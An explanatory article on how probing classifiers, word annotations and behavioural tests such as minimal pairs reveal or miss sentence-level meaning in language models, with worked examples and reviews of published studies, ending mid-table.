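# Why probing tasks and behavioural tests can miss high-level meaning in neural networks

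## What counts as finding meaning inside a neural network

A neural language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It produces fluent text even though nobody gives it rules of grammar or tells it what a noun is, so researchers want to know what it has learned about language and where in the program that information is stored. This research is called interpretability. Its basic difficulty is that the inside of a language model consists of long lists of unlabelled numbers.

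By the late 2010s, researchers had several ways to interpret the numbers inside a neural network. They trained a small second model to predict a chosen property from these numbers, compared the numbers with linguists' annotations of each word, or measured the network's behaviour. In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) argued that such methods can be informative but that high-level meaning is difficult to capture in a language task or a behavioural measure. They proposed using recordings of the human brain as an additional benchmark. Whether they were right depends on what each method measures and on what "high-level meaning" is, which they did not define where they raised the objection.

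### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. At this point, "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money.

The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models share a design called the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a running sum. Every layer adds two things to each token's list. The attention step gives a weight to each token it can draw on, mixes their lists in those proportions, and adds the result. This is how information about "river" gets into the numbers for "bank". The feed-forward step works on one token at a time: it compares the token's list with patterns learned in training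 and adds a stored list for each pattern that matches. In short:

state after a layer = state before it + attention update + feed-forward update

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same equation for recent models. After the last layer, another matrix converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To write text, the program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

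A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes for a word or text at one of its layers. The basic version of BERT, a 2018 model that appears in much of the older research, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. BERT is tiny by present standards, but it still produces 60 hidden states, or 46,080 numbers, for a five-word sentence (one token per word).

What a researcher can find depends on which word's hidden state they examine. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, distinguishes masked models such as BERT, which fill in a blank using the whole sentence, from causal models, which predict the next word from the preceding words only. Today's chatbots grew out of causal models. When a causal model processes "The dog chased the cat", the hidden state for "dog" depends only on "The dog", so no layer of it can reflect the chase. The state at "chased" can reflect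 that the dog did the chasing, but the state can't reflect what was chased until "cat". A researcher who looks for the whole event at "dog" will not find it, even if the model represents it at "cat".

### Probes, word annotations and behavioural measures

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property of the input from a network's hidden states. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers trained such models on brain activity for years before anyone applied them to language models (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*).

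Suppose the property is part of speech. A researcher takes sentences with every word labelled as a noun, verb and so on, and runs them through the network, keeping its parameters fixed. The researcher stores the hidden states from one layer and fits the probe to some of them, adjusting it until it gives the correct labels high probability. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the network as a function f, with f_l(x) its hidden state for input x at layer l, and the probe as a function g, which maps f_l(x) to a label z. The property's decodability is how well the probe predicts the labels for hidden states that were not used to fit it.

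Most probes are linear. To distinguish singular from plural in BERT, a linear probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers in a word's representation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the word as plural if the total is above zero. Researchers keep probes this small because a large enough probe could work out the grammar by itself. *What do your logits know?* (2026) still describes the standard probe as a light, usually linear classifier whose accuracy serves as a proxy for how accessible the information is.

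Belinkov points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as on the network. Someone also has to choose the property beforehand, so a probe cannot find a kind of meaning that nobody thought to label.

Nearly all probes of language models are decoders, which predict labels from hidden states. Ivanova and colleagues contrast them with encoders, which predict hidden states from labels and measure how much of the variation in the states the labels account for. A property may be perfectly decodable and still account for only a small fraction of that variation, because a decoder uses only the part that helps predict the label.

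In a task probe, the labels come from a language task that researchers have designed to detect one kind of information. The labels may apply to whole sentences (such as whether the main verb is in the past tense) or to single words. A word annotation is a label attached to each word, such as its part of speech, semantic category or number of letters. Researchers can turn annotations into a probing task by training a probe to predict them, but they can also use annotations without a probe, for instance by checking whether words with the same label have similar hidden states.

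"Behavioural measure" is the slipperiest of the terms, because it has two senses that have little to do with each other.

One kind of behavioural test judges a network against human responses. Researchers ask people to rate how similar "cup" and "mug" are, or track their eyes as they read, and then check how well numbers from the network correspond to the responses. Reading times are a common choice. As *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) notes, researchers have used the Provo Corpus, which records the eye movements of people reading short passages, to argue that reading times are related to surprisal, which is high when a language model gives a word a low probability.

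In the other sense, "behaviour" means the network's own output on a test. For example, a researcher can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that tracks the subject should favour "are", even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Jumelet notes that such tests need no access to a model's internals, which makes them useful for comparing models with different designs. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) also uses "behavioral" for outputs, but more strictly, to cover only the model's discrete answers and not the probabilities behind them.

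Toneva and Wehbe do not say which sense they intend. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a word embedding can align with "behavioral measures of semantics", which suggests they mean human responses. The objection is worth testing in both senses, but evidence about one does not carry over to the other. For example, measuring how much readers slow down at a word provides evidence only about the readers.

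### Levels of meaning

High-level meaning is meaning above the single word, and there is a lot of room up there.

At the level of the word, the question is what "bank" means in "She rowed to the bank". Even this takes some context.

Sentence roles specify who did what to whom. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same five words but describe opposite events. Ordinary word annotations don't capture the difference. Both sentences follow the pattern determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, their words have three, three, six, three and three letters, and an animal appears on each side of the verb. If a network's hidden states encoded only these facts, a probe could score perfectly on all of them even though nothing in the network distinguished the chaser from the chased. However, an annotator could mark each noun as agent (the one who acts) or patient (the one acted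 upon), which would give "dog" a different label in each sentence. A label on a single word can therefore carry meaning that depends on the whole sentence, so annotations and high-level meaning are less clearly separate than the 2019 objection suggests.

Psychologists who study reading have a useful vocabulary for meaning above the level of sentence roles. *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* describes Walter Kintsch's common scheme, in which readers build three layers: the literal words and syntax, then a "textbase" of the ideas the text states, then a situation model that adds background knowledge. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, define situation models as "integrated mental representations of a described state of affairs".

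Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, gives the example "The egg is in the carton." A reader who has grasped the situation takes the egg to be whole, although this isn't stated. An egg in a skillet has a different shape. Zwaan also recalls a well-known test passage that begins by explaining that a procedure is simple and continues "First you arrange things into different groups". The grammar is easy, and so is working out that you do the arranging and the things end up in groups. But a reader who has worked out these roles still doesn't know what is going on until they see the title, *Washing Clothes*.

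In the account Zwaan summarises, readers connect the events of a story along at least five dimensions: time, space, the people and objects involved, cause, and the goals the events serve. For example, most readers of "Anna lost her keys. She spent the night at her sister's" will suppose that Anna was locked out, though this is not stated.

The remaining level is what the speaker intends. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to the other workers. The word conventionally means a slab, but the builder means that someone should bring one.

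These levels come from the study of human readers and speakers, and a network might not separate them or build them in this order. Researchers can still use them to specify which level a result concerns. The claim that "the model represents meaning" could refer to any of the five, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Four questions to ask of any result

Suppose a probe picks out the chaser in sentences like the two above almost every time. What has the researcher found?

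Finding meaning inside a neural network requires, at the least, that a semantic property can be read from the hidden states. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* expresses this as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the uncertainty about the label Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state h is known. A probe that succeeds on new data gives a lower bound on this quantity. Failure is weaker evidence, because another probe might have succeeded. Even success shows only that the information can be decoded. Ivanova and colleagues cite neuroscientists' name for this problem, "decoding from the retina". A strong enough decoder could identify objects from activity in the retina, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects.

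A probe can score well by detecting a different property from the one the researcher named. In both "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", the chaser is the first noun, so a probe that detects only word order would score exactly as well as one that detects who acts on whom. The test can distinguish the two probes only if it includes a sentence such as "The cat was chased by the dog", where the chaser comes second.

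A network may carry information that it does not use. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink that the printing factory had in stock. Someone finding their way uses only the information about the streets, so in Yetman's view the map represents only the streets. Yetman offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A probe directly tests only the first condition. To test the others, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change the hidden states and check whether the outputs change as they would if the network used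 the feature.

Harding's criteria are close to Yetman's but add that it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. In a hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a hidden state can represent a noun as a verb and the rest of the network then uses that incorrect representation. Harding's notion of representation is stricter than the usual one in machine learning, where any hidden state counts as a "representation". Much of the disagreement about what language models represent comes from people switching between the two meanings.

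The last question is whether the meaning was in the text at all. A reader who sees only the word "Slab!" cannot tell whether the builder wants a slab, is naming one, or is warning that one is about to fall. Cheng and Cotterell define context as everything other than the current utterance, so it includes both the earlier conversation and the building site. If a probe fails to recover what the builder meant, the network may have lost the information or never received it. Reading other texts about slabs would not reveal what this builder wanted. The sentence about the egg in the carton also leaves something out, that the egg is whole, but a network could have learned enough about eggs and cartons from other texts to fill that gap.

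## The case for probing with labelled language tasks

In the mid-2010s, researchers usually compared sentence embeddings (single lists of numbers that stand for whole sentences) by feeding them into practical systems, such as ones that classify reviews as favourable or not, and seeing which system did best. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, objected that this comparison is very coarse and reveals little about what an embedding contains. A good score can also come from a simple shortcut. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, mention a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where just checking for negation words gives good accuracy.

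Both groups instead tested one simple property at a time. Conneau and colleagues argued that the results of a simple task are harder to misinterpret, that misleading cues are easier to remove from it, and that the same task works on any network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They wrote that if a classifier can learn to predict the tense of the main verb from the embeddings, the network is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates".

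A researcher can also repeat the same test at every layer. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes an early example in which Shi and colleagues trained networks to translate English into French and German, ran them on annotated English text and trained classifiers on the hidden states. The lower layer kept more of the local grammatical detail and the upper layer more of the global, abstract information, a difference nobody could have found by reading the translations.

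### Training a probe, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's hidden states distinguish agents from patients, and has stored the states of labelled nouns from one layer. A linear probe estimates the probability that a noun with hidden state h is an agent:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here w is the list of weights, w · h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is the constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training starts with every weight at zero and corrects the weights after each example:

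new w = w + η(z − p)h

new b = b + η(z − p)

The label z is 1 for an agent and 0 for a patient, and η sets the size of the correction. Each correction raises the probability of the right label.

As an example, consider the sentence "The dog chased the cat", with hidden states of three numbers instead of 768. The state for "dog" is (2, −1, 0.5), the state for "cat" is (−1, 1, 1), and η = 1. The untrained probe gives "dog" a probability of 0.5. The right answer is 1, so the correction adds half of the state for "dog" to the weights, which become (1, −0.5, 0.25), and b becomes 0.5. For "cat", the total is now −1 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5 = −0.75, which gives a probability of 0.32. The right answer is 0, so the correction subtracts 0.32 times the state for "cat" from the weights, which become about (1.32, −0.82, −0.07), and b becomes about 0.18.

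The researcher then tests the probe on "fox" from a sentence it was not trained on, with state (1, 0, 2). The total is 1.32 − 0.14 + 0.18 = 1.36, which gives a probability of about 0.80, so the probe labels the fox an agent. Researchers train a real probe on thousands of examples, usually going through them several times. If there are more than two labels, the probe has a separate list of weights for each label and uses softmax to turn the totals into probabilities.

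A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Belinkov reports that researchers have compared probes with always guessing the most common label, with probes trained on simpler inputs such as plain word embeddings, and with probes trained on a network with random weights. Some also run control tasks with arbitrary labels to check how much the probe can memorise. The researcher then repeats the procedure for other layers and networks, using the same sentences and labels. Comparisons between networks still aren't perfectly equal, because a network with longer hidden states gives the probe more weights to fit.

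### What the early tasks found

Adi and colleagues began with some of the most basic facts about a sentence: how many words it has, which words they are, and their order. They compared two kinds of sentence embedding. One came from an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word, which they had trained to reproduce each sentence from its embedding. The other was the average of the sentence's word embeddings.

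The word-order probe predicted which of two words came first in a sentence. Its accuracy was 91% with the largest LSTM embeddings and 70% with the averages, compared with 50% for guessing. An average is the same whatever order the words are in, so the averages presumably beat guessing because some English words tend to come before others.

Averaged word vectors also encoded sentence length surprisingly well. Probes put sentences into the right one of eight length bands 45% to 65% of the time, against about 20% for always choosing the most common band. When Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, accuracy barely fell, so the probes were not relying on particular words. The likely explanation is that an average tends to get closer to zero as more words go into it. This example shows a strength of probing, since the task was simple enough for them to find a likely reason for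 an unexpected score. They also acknowledged that their tasks did not measure syntactic or semantic generalisation.

Conneau and colleagues went further, with ten tasks grouped as surface, syntactic or semantic. Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, taken from books. The table gives the accuracy of their probes, in per cent, on averaged word embeddings and on an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions. The LSTM appears twice, first with random weights and then after training to translate English into German.

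| Task | What the probe must predict | Commonest label | Word average | Random weights | Trained to translate | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length bands | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Tree depth | How deeply phrases nest | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
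| Top constituents | The sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Swapped neighbours | Whether two adjacent words have traded places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
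| Odd word | Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Swapped clauses | Whether two joined clauses have traded places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

The last five are the "semantic" tasks. Averaging the word embeddings discards word order but still scores at least 79.8% on three of them. Conneau and colleagues found that this is because the tense of the main verb is also the majority tense of the whole sentence in 95.2% of the tense test sentences, and the same holds for number in 75.9% of the subject sentences and 78.7% of the object sentences. A probe can therefore do well by detecting whether most verbs are in the past tense, without identifying the main verb. Conneau and colleagues kept the target words of the test sentences out of the training set, but that can't prevent this.

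Probes can score above the ceilings for tense and number. An automatic parser supplied the labels for these tasks, and each ceiling is the share of 200 sentences that one of the researchers judged the parser to have labelled correctly. On tense, even the word average scores above the ceiling. A probe can do this by learning the parser's mistakes, which is how Conneau and colleagues explain the very high scores of another network they had trained to predict parse trees.

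### How semantic were the semantic tasks?

Tense is arguably part of meaning, because it helps to place an event in time, which is one of the ways readers connect the events of a story. But knowing that an event is in the past is a very small part of understanding what happened. The number tasks concern whether one or several things take part in an event. To solve them properly, a network has to identify the subject or object, which is only a step towards who did what to whom. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" get the same labels on all three tasks, so a network could score perfectly without representing who did the chasing. Conneau and colleagues called the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks "somewhat arbitrary".

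The odd-word task goes beyond single words. A word is odd only in relation to the others in the sentence, so spotting it can require a sense of what the sentence is about. In one altered sentence, the narrator wonders whether something is real or a "spoonful", where the original had "ploy". Yet the network with random weights scored 73.3% and the trained one 73.4%, so whatever the probe detected did not come from learning to translate. Some altered sentences also still make sense, such as one with a large round "onion" in place of a large round "cork".

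Of the five, the swapped-clauses task comes closest to testing high-level meaning. For example, it changes "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one" to "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories". The swap keeps all the words but changes how one thought leads to the next. Training raised the score by about eight points. However, the probe only has to detect whether the clauses are in their original order, and it might do so from a pronoun that appears too early or an unusual opening. It can do this without any record of what the speaker can still feel, or why it matters that these are memories.

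Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018), in *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, tested more directly whether embeddings capture who does what to whom. They compared sentences in triplets, without training a probe. One triplet was "Lilly loves Imogen", "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and "Imogen loves Lilly". The first two sentences mean the same thing, so if embeddings mainly reflected meaning, the embeddings of those two should be more alike than those of the first and third. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

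All five methods tested did badly. Across 445 such items, the best method got 4.7% right, and the three based on averaging got none. InferSent, a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, got 2.2%. But InferSent handled negation well. In 91.1% of triplets, it placed a sentence such as "The man is talking" closer to a paraphrase ("The man is chatting") than to its negation ("The man isn't talking"). Averaged word embeddings did so in only 13.1%. So a network may do well on one aspect of sentence meaning and fail almost completely on another, and a single score for "semantics" would hide this.

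InferSent may still encode who loves whom, despite its failure on argument order. Cosine similarity uses the whole embedding, most of which may reflect the words and their order, so it could miss a distinction encoded in a small part. A probe trained on that distinction might find it. This is an advantage over a raw similarity score, although training also gives the probe more opportunity to pick up something else.

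### Word annotations and links between words

Researchers like word annotations because annotators can apply them consistently, large labelled collections already exist, and every sentence provides many examples. But a scheme with one label per word can't fully describe a word that has more than one role. In "The cat that the dog chased slept", the cat is both the patient of the chasing and the one who sleeps, so a single label has to leave out one of these roles.

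A row of labels doesn't record how the words combine. In "The dog chased the cat and the fox followed the hen", an annotator marks the dog and the fox as agents, and the cat and the hen as patients. If the dog instead chased the hen and the fox followed the cat, all four animals would keep their labels, even though the sentence would describe different events.

The set of labels is also fixed in advance, so anything unusual has to be given one of them. The task on main phrases in the table above had 20 labels, one for each of the 19 most frequent sequences and one for all the others. A probe could get every answer in that last category right without telling the constructions in it apart.

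These are problems with labelling single words, which labelled tasks don't have to do. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, labelled each pair of words with the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. "Chef" is one link from "was", because it's the chef who was out of food.

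Hewitt and Manning's probe consists of a matrix B, which transforms every hidden state in the same way. The predicted number of links between words i and j is the squared distance between their transformed states:

d(i, j) = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ(B(h_i − h_j))

You subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the difference by B, square each number in the result and add up the squares. Training adjusts B to bring these sums as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in human-annotated trees. To recover a tree for a new sentence, you connect all its words in the way that minimizes the total distance.

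According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links in test sentences from layer 7 of the basic version of BERT, and 82.5% from layer 15 of the larger version. It could not recover whole trees from baselines such as word embeddings that ignore context. So the hidden states contain a good deal of information about how words group together, not just about each word separately. A labelled task can therefore capture structure that no list of word annotations would.

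The structural probe still can't distinguish the dog's role from the cat's in "The dog chased the cat". Each animal is one link from "chased" and two links from the other, and reversing their roles leaves all three distances the same. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the tree, but that doesn't help because both animals sit directly below the verb. A later method, the Polar Probe, also uses the direction between two states to distinguish types of link. The structural probe supports a claim about grammatical structure, which Hewitt carefully limits to structure that this kind of probe can extract.

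### From layer to layer

If each layer of a network builds on the one before, simpler properties might become readable in earlier layers. Tenney and colleagues (2019) looked for this order in BERT in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They let a probe combine all the layers and examined which ones it weighted most heavily. They also measured how much the probe's score improved as they added each layer. Information about parts of speech came first, followed by the names of people and places and the grammatical links between words. Coreference, or whether two expressions such as "Anna" and "she" refer to the same person, came late. This is roughly the order in which engineers used to arrange the separate programs of a language-processing system.

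Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah found a similar progression in BERT, with surface features in the lower layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch version of BERT, but with the information for each task spread over many layers. The most useful layers were generally early in the second half of the network. Information can also fade in later layers, where it became harder to tell which words were nouns or adjectives.

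The picture from BERT, an old model, has only partly held up in the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3 in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They used no labels for meaning. For each of about 2,000 sentences, they generated a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these were "The rules must be followed with care" and "We can barely see the stars". They then measured to what extent sentences whose hidden states lie close together have counterparts that also lie close together, on a scale from 0 for unrelated sets to 1.

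When the hidden states of the last six tokens were joined end to end, the sentences matched for grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer. The paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. So meaning emerges later than grammar but doesn't replace it. Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the states of each sentence's translations into six languages and removed that component from the original sentence's states. Grammatical similarity hardly changed, so the network stores grammar and meaning at least partly separately.

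This is better evidence about sentence meaning than any score for tense, and it doesn't depend on someone's list of categories. But sentences about the same topic would probably lie close together in both sets even if the network no longer represented who did what. To rule that out, you would need sentence pairs like the ones about Lilly and Imogen.

### Current collections

Probing with labels is still common in 2026. One line of work uses WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and records relations between the sets, such as that a beagle is a kind of dog. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) took 1,000 word pairs each for synonyms, antonyms (opposites), broader terms ("dog" and "animal") and narrower terms ("dog" and "beagle"). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The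 word A relates to B". A linear probe then had to classify each pair as one of the five types, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B (2024), the probe identified 98% of the antonyms, 84% of the narrower terms, 75% of the broader terms and 74% of the synonyms. For Pythia-70M, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, the figures were 68%, 58%, 54% and 49%, in the same order. The order of difficulty is the same in both models, and most of the information is in the middle layers. Larger models evidently hold more readable information about how word meanings relate. But "The word A relates to B" doesn't describe a situation, so the task is a fair test of vocabulary but can't show us anything about stories.

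A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which words it was trained on. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Ravichander and colleagues on broader terms in BERT. The probe's accuracy was above 90% when it had seen the narrower word of each pair in training, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. Diera and Scherp kept the words in their training and test sets separate, so this flaw doesn't explain their results.

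Cao and colleagues trained probes on more than 6.8 million examples covering six relations. Their probe multiplies the states of two words through a separate matrix for each relation, to check whether words in that relation to a target occupy their own region of the network's space. The regions were clearest for one-way relations, such as a dog being a kind of animal, and less clear for relations that hold both ways, such as being antonyms. But Diera and Scherp found antonyms the easiest relation. The two groups used different models, sentences and probes, so I would not trust either ranking as a general fact about language models until someone varies these one at a time.

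*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) is the largest effort to put such comparisons in order. It first reviewed 274 probing studies, which covered 289 tasks and 161 models with very little overlap. Only part-of-speech tagging had been tried on more than a fifth of the models. It then assembled 208 datasets covering 66 linguistic phenomena and ran linear probes on 59 models, repeating each test five times and using control tasks as a check.

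The models encoded word forms and sentence structure more strongly than semantics, reasoning or discourse, which fits the suspicion that probes succeed most easily at the lower levels. Scores generally rose with model size, but BERT, with 110 million parameters, gave more stable part-of-speech results for common words than a causal model with 70 billion. This is probably because BERT can use the whole sentence at every word.

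Holmes probes the last layer of each model, but meaning was most readable in the middle layers in both the WordNet probes and the DeepSeek-V3 experiment. The last layer of a causal model feeds directly into the next-token prediction, so the lower semantic scores there may underestimate how much information about meaning the earlier layers contain. The datasets also differ in difficulty and number of labels, which makes the gap between syntax and discourse harder to interpret than a gap between two models on the same dataset.

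Holmes defines semantics as "the meaning of words", which is much narrower than high-level meaning. But its semantic tasks also cover semantic roles, and its discourse tasks involve whole passages, such as choosing the sentence that comes next. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which uses a version called FlashHolmes that needs less computation, gives the breakdown: 19 tasks on word forms, 75 on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse and 19 on reasoning. Fewer than one task in seven concerns discourse, so a model's overall score depends mostly on smaller units of language.

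## The case for behavioural tests, and what they cannot separate

A probe works only on systems that turn text into lists of numbers, and only for researchers with access to those numbers. Behavioural tests have neither limitation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests neural networks by marking their answers to questions about pairs of sentences, and notes that the same sentences could test a program built from hand-written rules just as easily.

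A behavioural test also makes no assumption about how a system stores meaning. A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum can extract. If a network encoded the chaser and the chased nonlinearly, the probe would fail, but the network could still correctly answer "Which animal ran away?" For many purposes, a correct answer is enough. If you ask a program to summarise a contract, you need it to get right who owes money to whom, whichever layer holds that information.

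It is hard to know what to conclude from a behavioural test score, and the problem differs depending on whether "behaviour" means human responses or the network's own outputs.

### Word-similarity ratings

Researchers used human ratings to map meaning before neural language models existed. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people in the 1950s to place concepts such as "dictator" on scales between opposites such as kind and cruel. Ratings on many scales gave each concept a position in a space. Later researchers computed such positions from text and used the distance between two words to estimate how much they differ in meaning.

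To test a network against such ratings, a researcher ranks the same word pairs twice, by people's ratings and by how close the network's numbers are. A common measure of how well the two orderings agree is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of word pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank in the human ordering and its rank in the network's. ρ is 1 if the orderings match and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose people rank four pairs, from most to least similar, as cup and mug, dog and cat, cup and coffee, dog and carton. The network puts cup and coffee first and leaves the other three in the same order. The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The network seems to rank things that go together as if they were alike, but you can't tell that from the 0.4.

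Hidden states are harder to compare with the ratings, because they depend on context and the ratings usually don't. Someone who rates how similar "bank" and "shore" are sees the words without a sentence. The researcher must therefore either run each word through the network alone or average its hidden states over many sentences. Both methods discard much of what distinguishes a hidden state from a fixed word embedding.

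A rating also doesn't show how two things are alike. Cup and bowl might get the same score as cup and glass, the first pair because of their material and the second because of how people use them. Word ratings also contain no information about events. Rating whole sentences would help, but "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" share the same animals and action with the roles reversed, and two people could reasonably disagree about how much each should count towards a single score.

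### Can human judgements pick out the right model?

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a very large number of judgements can make up for how little information each one contains. They used pictures instead of words, with 4.5 million judgements from the THINGS collection, in which people looked at photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out.

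Avitan and Golan took twenty vision networks, and fitted a matrix W to each one that mixes and rescales the numbers in its final representation. If x_i is the network's list of numbers for picture i, the similarity of two pictures is

S_ij = (x_i W) · (x_j W)

and the predicted probability that a person chooses picture a as the odd one out is

p(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / (exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T))

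So the most likely choice is the picture outside the most similar pair. T controls how random the choices are. For example, if a dog and a cat have a similarity of 3, each has a similarity of 1 to a hammer, and T is 1, the hammer is chosen with a probability of 0.79. Avitan and Golan set T so that each network's simulated choices varied as much as people's do. One person's choice matched the most common choice of the others only 67.8% of the time.

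With the matrices fitted, several networks predicted human choices nearly as well as this variability permits, and no single one was significantly better than the others. Avitan and Golan then tested whether the method would have found the right network if there had been one. They replaced the human choices with artificial ones generated by one fitted network, refitted all twenty networks to those choices, and compared their predictions on new pictures. If the method works, the network that produced the choices should predict best. They ran 600 such simulations for each size of data set.

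With a few thousand judgements, the method picked the right network less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With 100,000 it did so less than half the time, and with 4.2 million still less than 80%. The mistakes were also skewed towards one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which repeatedly scored higher than the true source on the source's own data. In a larger set of thirty networks, the method couldn't reliably identify even the type of training the source had received (with labels, without labels, or on pictures with captions), getting this right 73.7% of the time.

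The networks are hard to tell apart in large part because the matrix W can make one network's similarities more like another's. When Avitan and Golan restricted W, the networks became easier to tell apart but predicted human choices much less well.

The percentages depend on which networks are compared, and the experiment covers only one task with pictures. But in a real comparison the human mind is not one of the candidates, which makes the problem worse. The result also matters for the alternative that Toneva and Wehbe proposed, because comparing networks with brain recordings usually involves fitting a regression too. Avitan and Golan caution that they can't tell from their simulations how severe the problem is for brain data.

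### Minimal pairs

A network's outputs give a more direct test of what it has learned, but the probability it assigns to a sentence is hard to interpret by itself. Long sentences and rare words lower that probability whether or not the grammar is right. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature being tested.

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs on subject-verb agreement, such as the choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number to the subject. They collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia and first trained a small LSTM specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong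 only 0.83% of the time.

The LSTM's high overall accuracy is weak evidence that it learned grammar. A network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, was wrong 4.2% of the time, so around 95% of ordinary sentences can be solved without much syntax. The gap was clearer on hard sentences. With four attractors before the verb, the LSTM's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only networks got up to 84% wrong.

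Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as an ordinary language model, without training it specifically on agreement, and it made more errors overall than the noun-only baseline. Even a far larger language model from Google was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor.

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates instead of searching for examples. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences. A language model computes a sentence's probability by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. Comparing whole sentences allows contrasts in which the error only becomes apparent later in the sentence. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which an LSTM and a simple model based on counts of short word sequences gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability,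 and the percentage for which people chose it.

| Contrast | Example | LSTM | Sequence counts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
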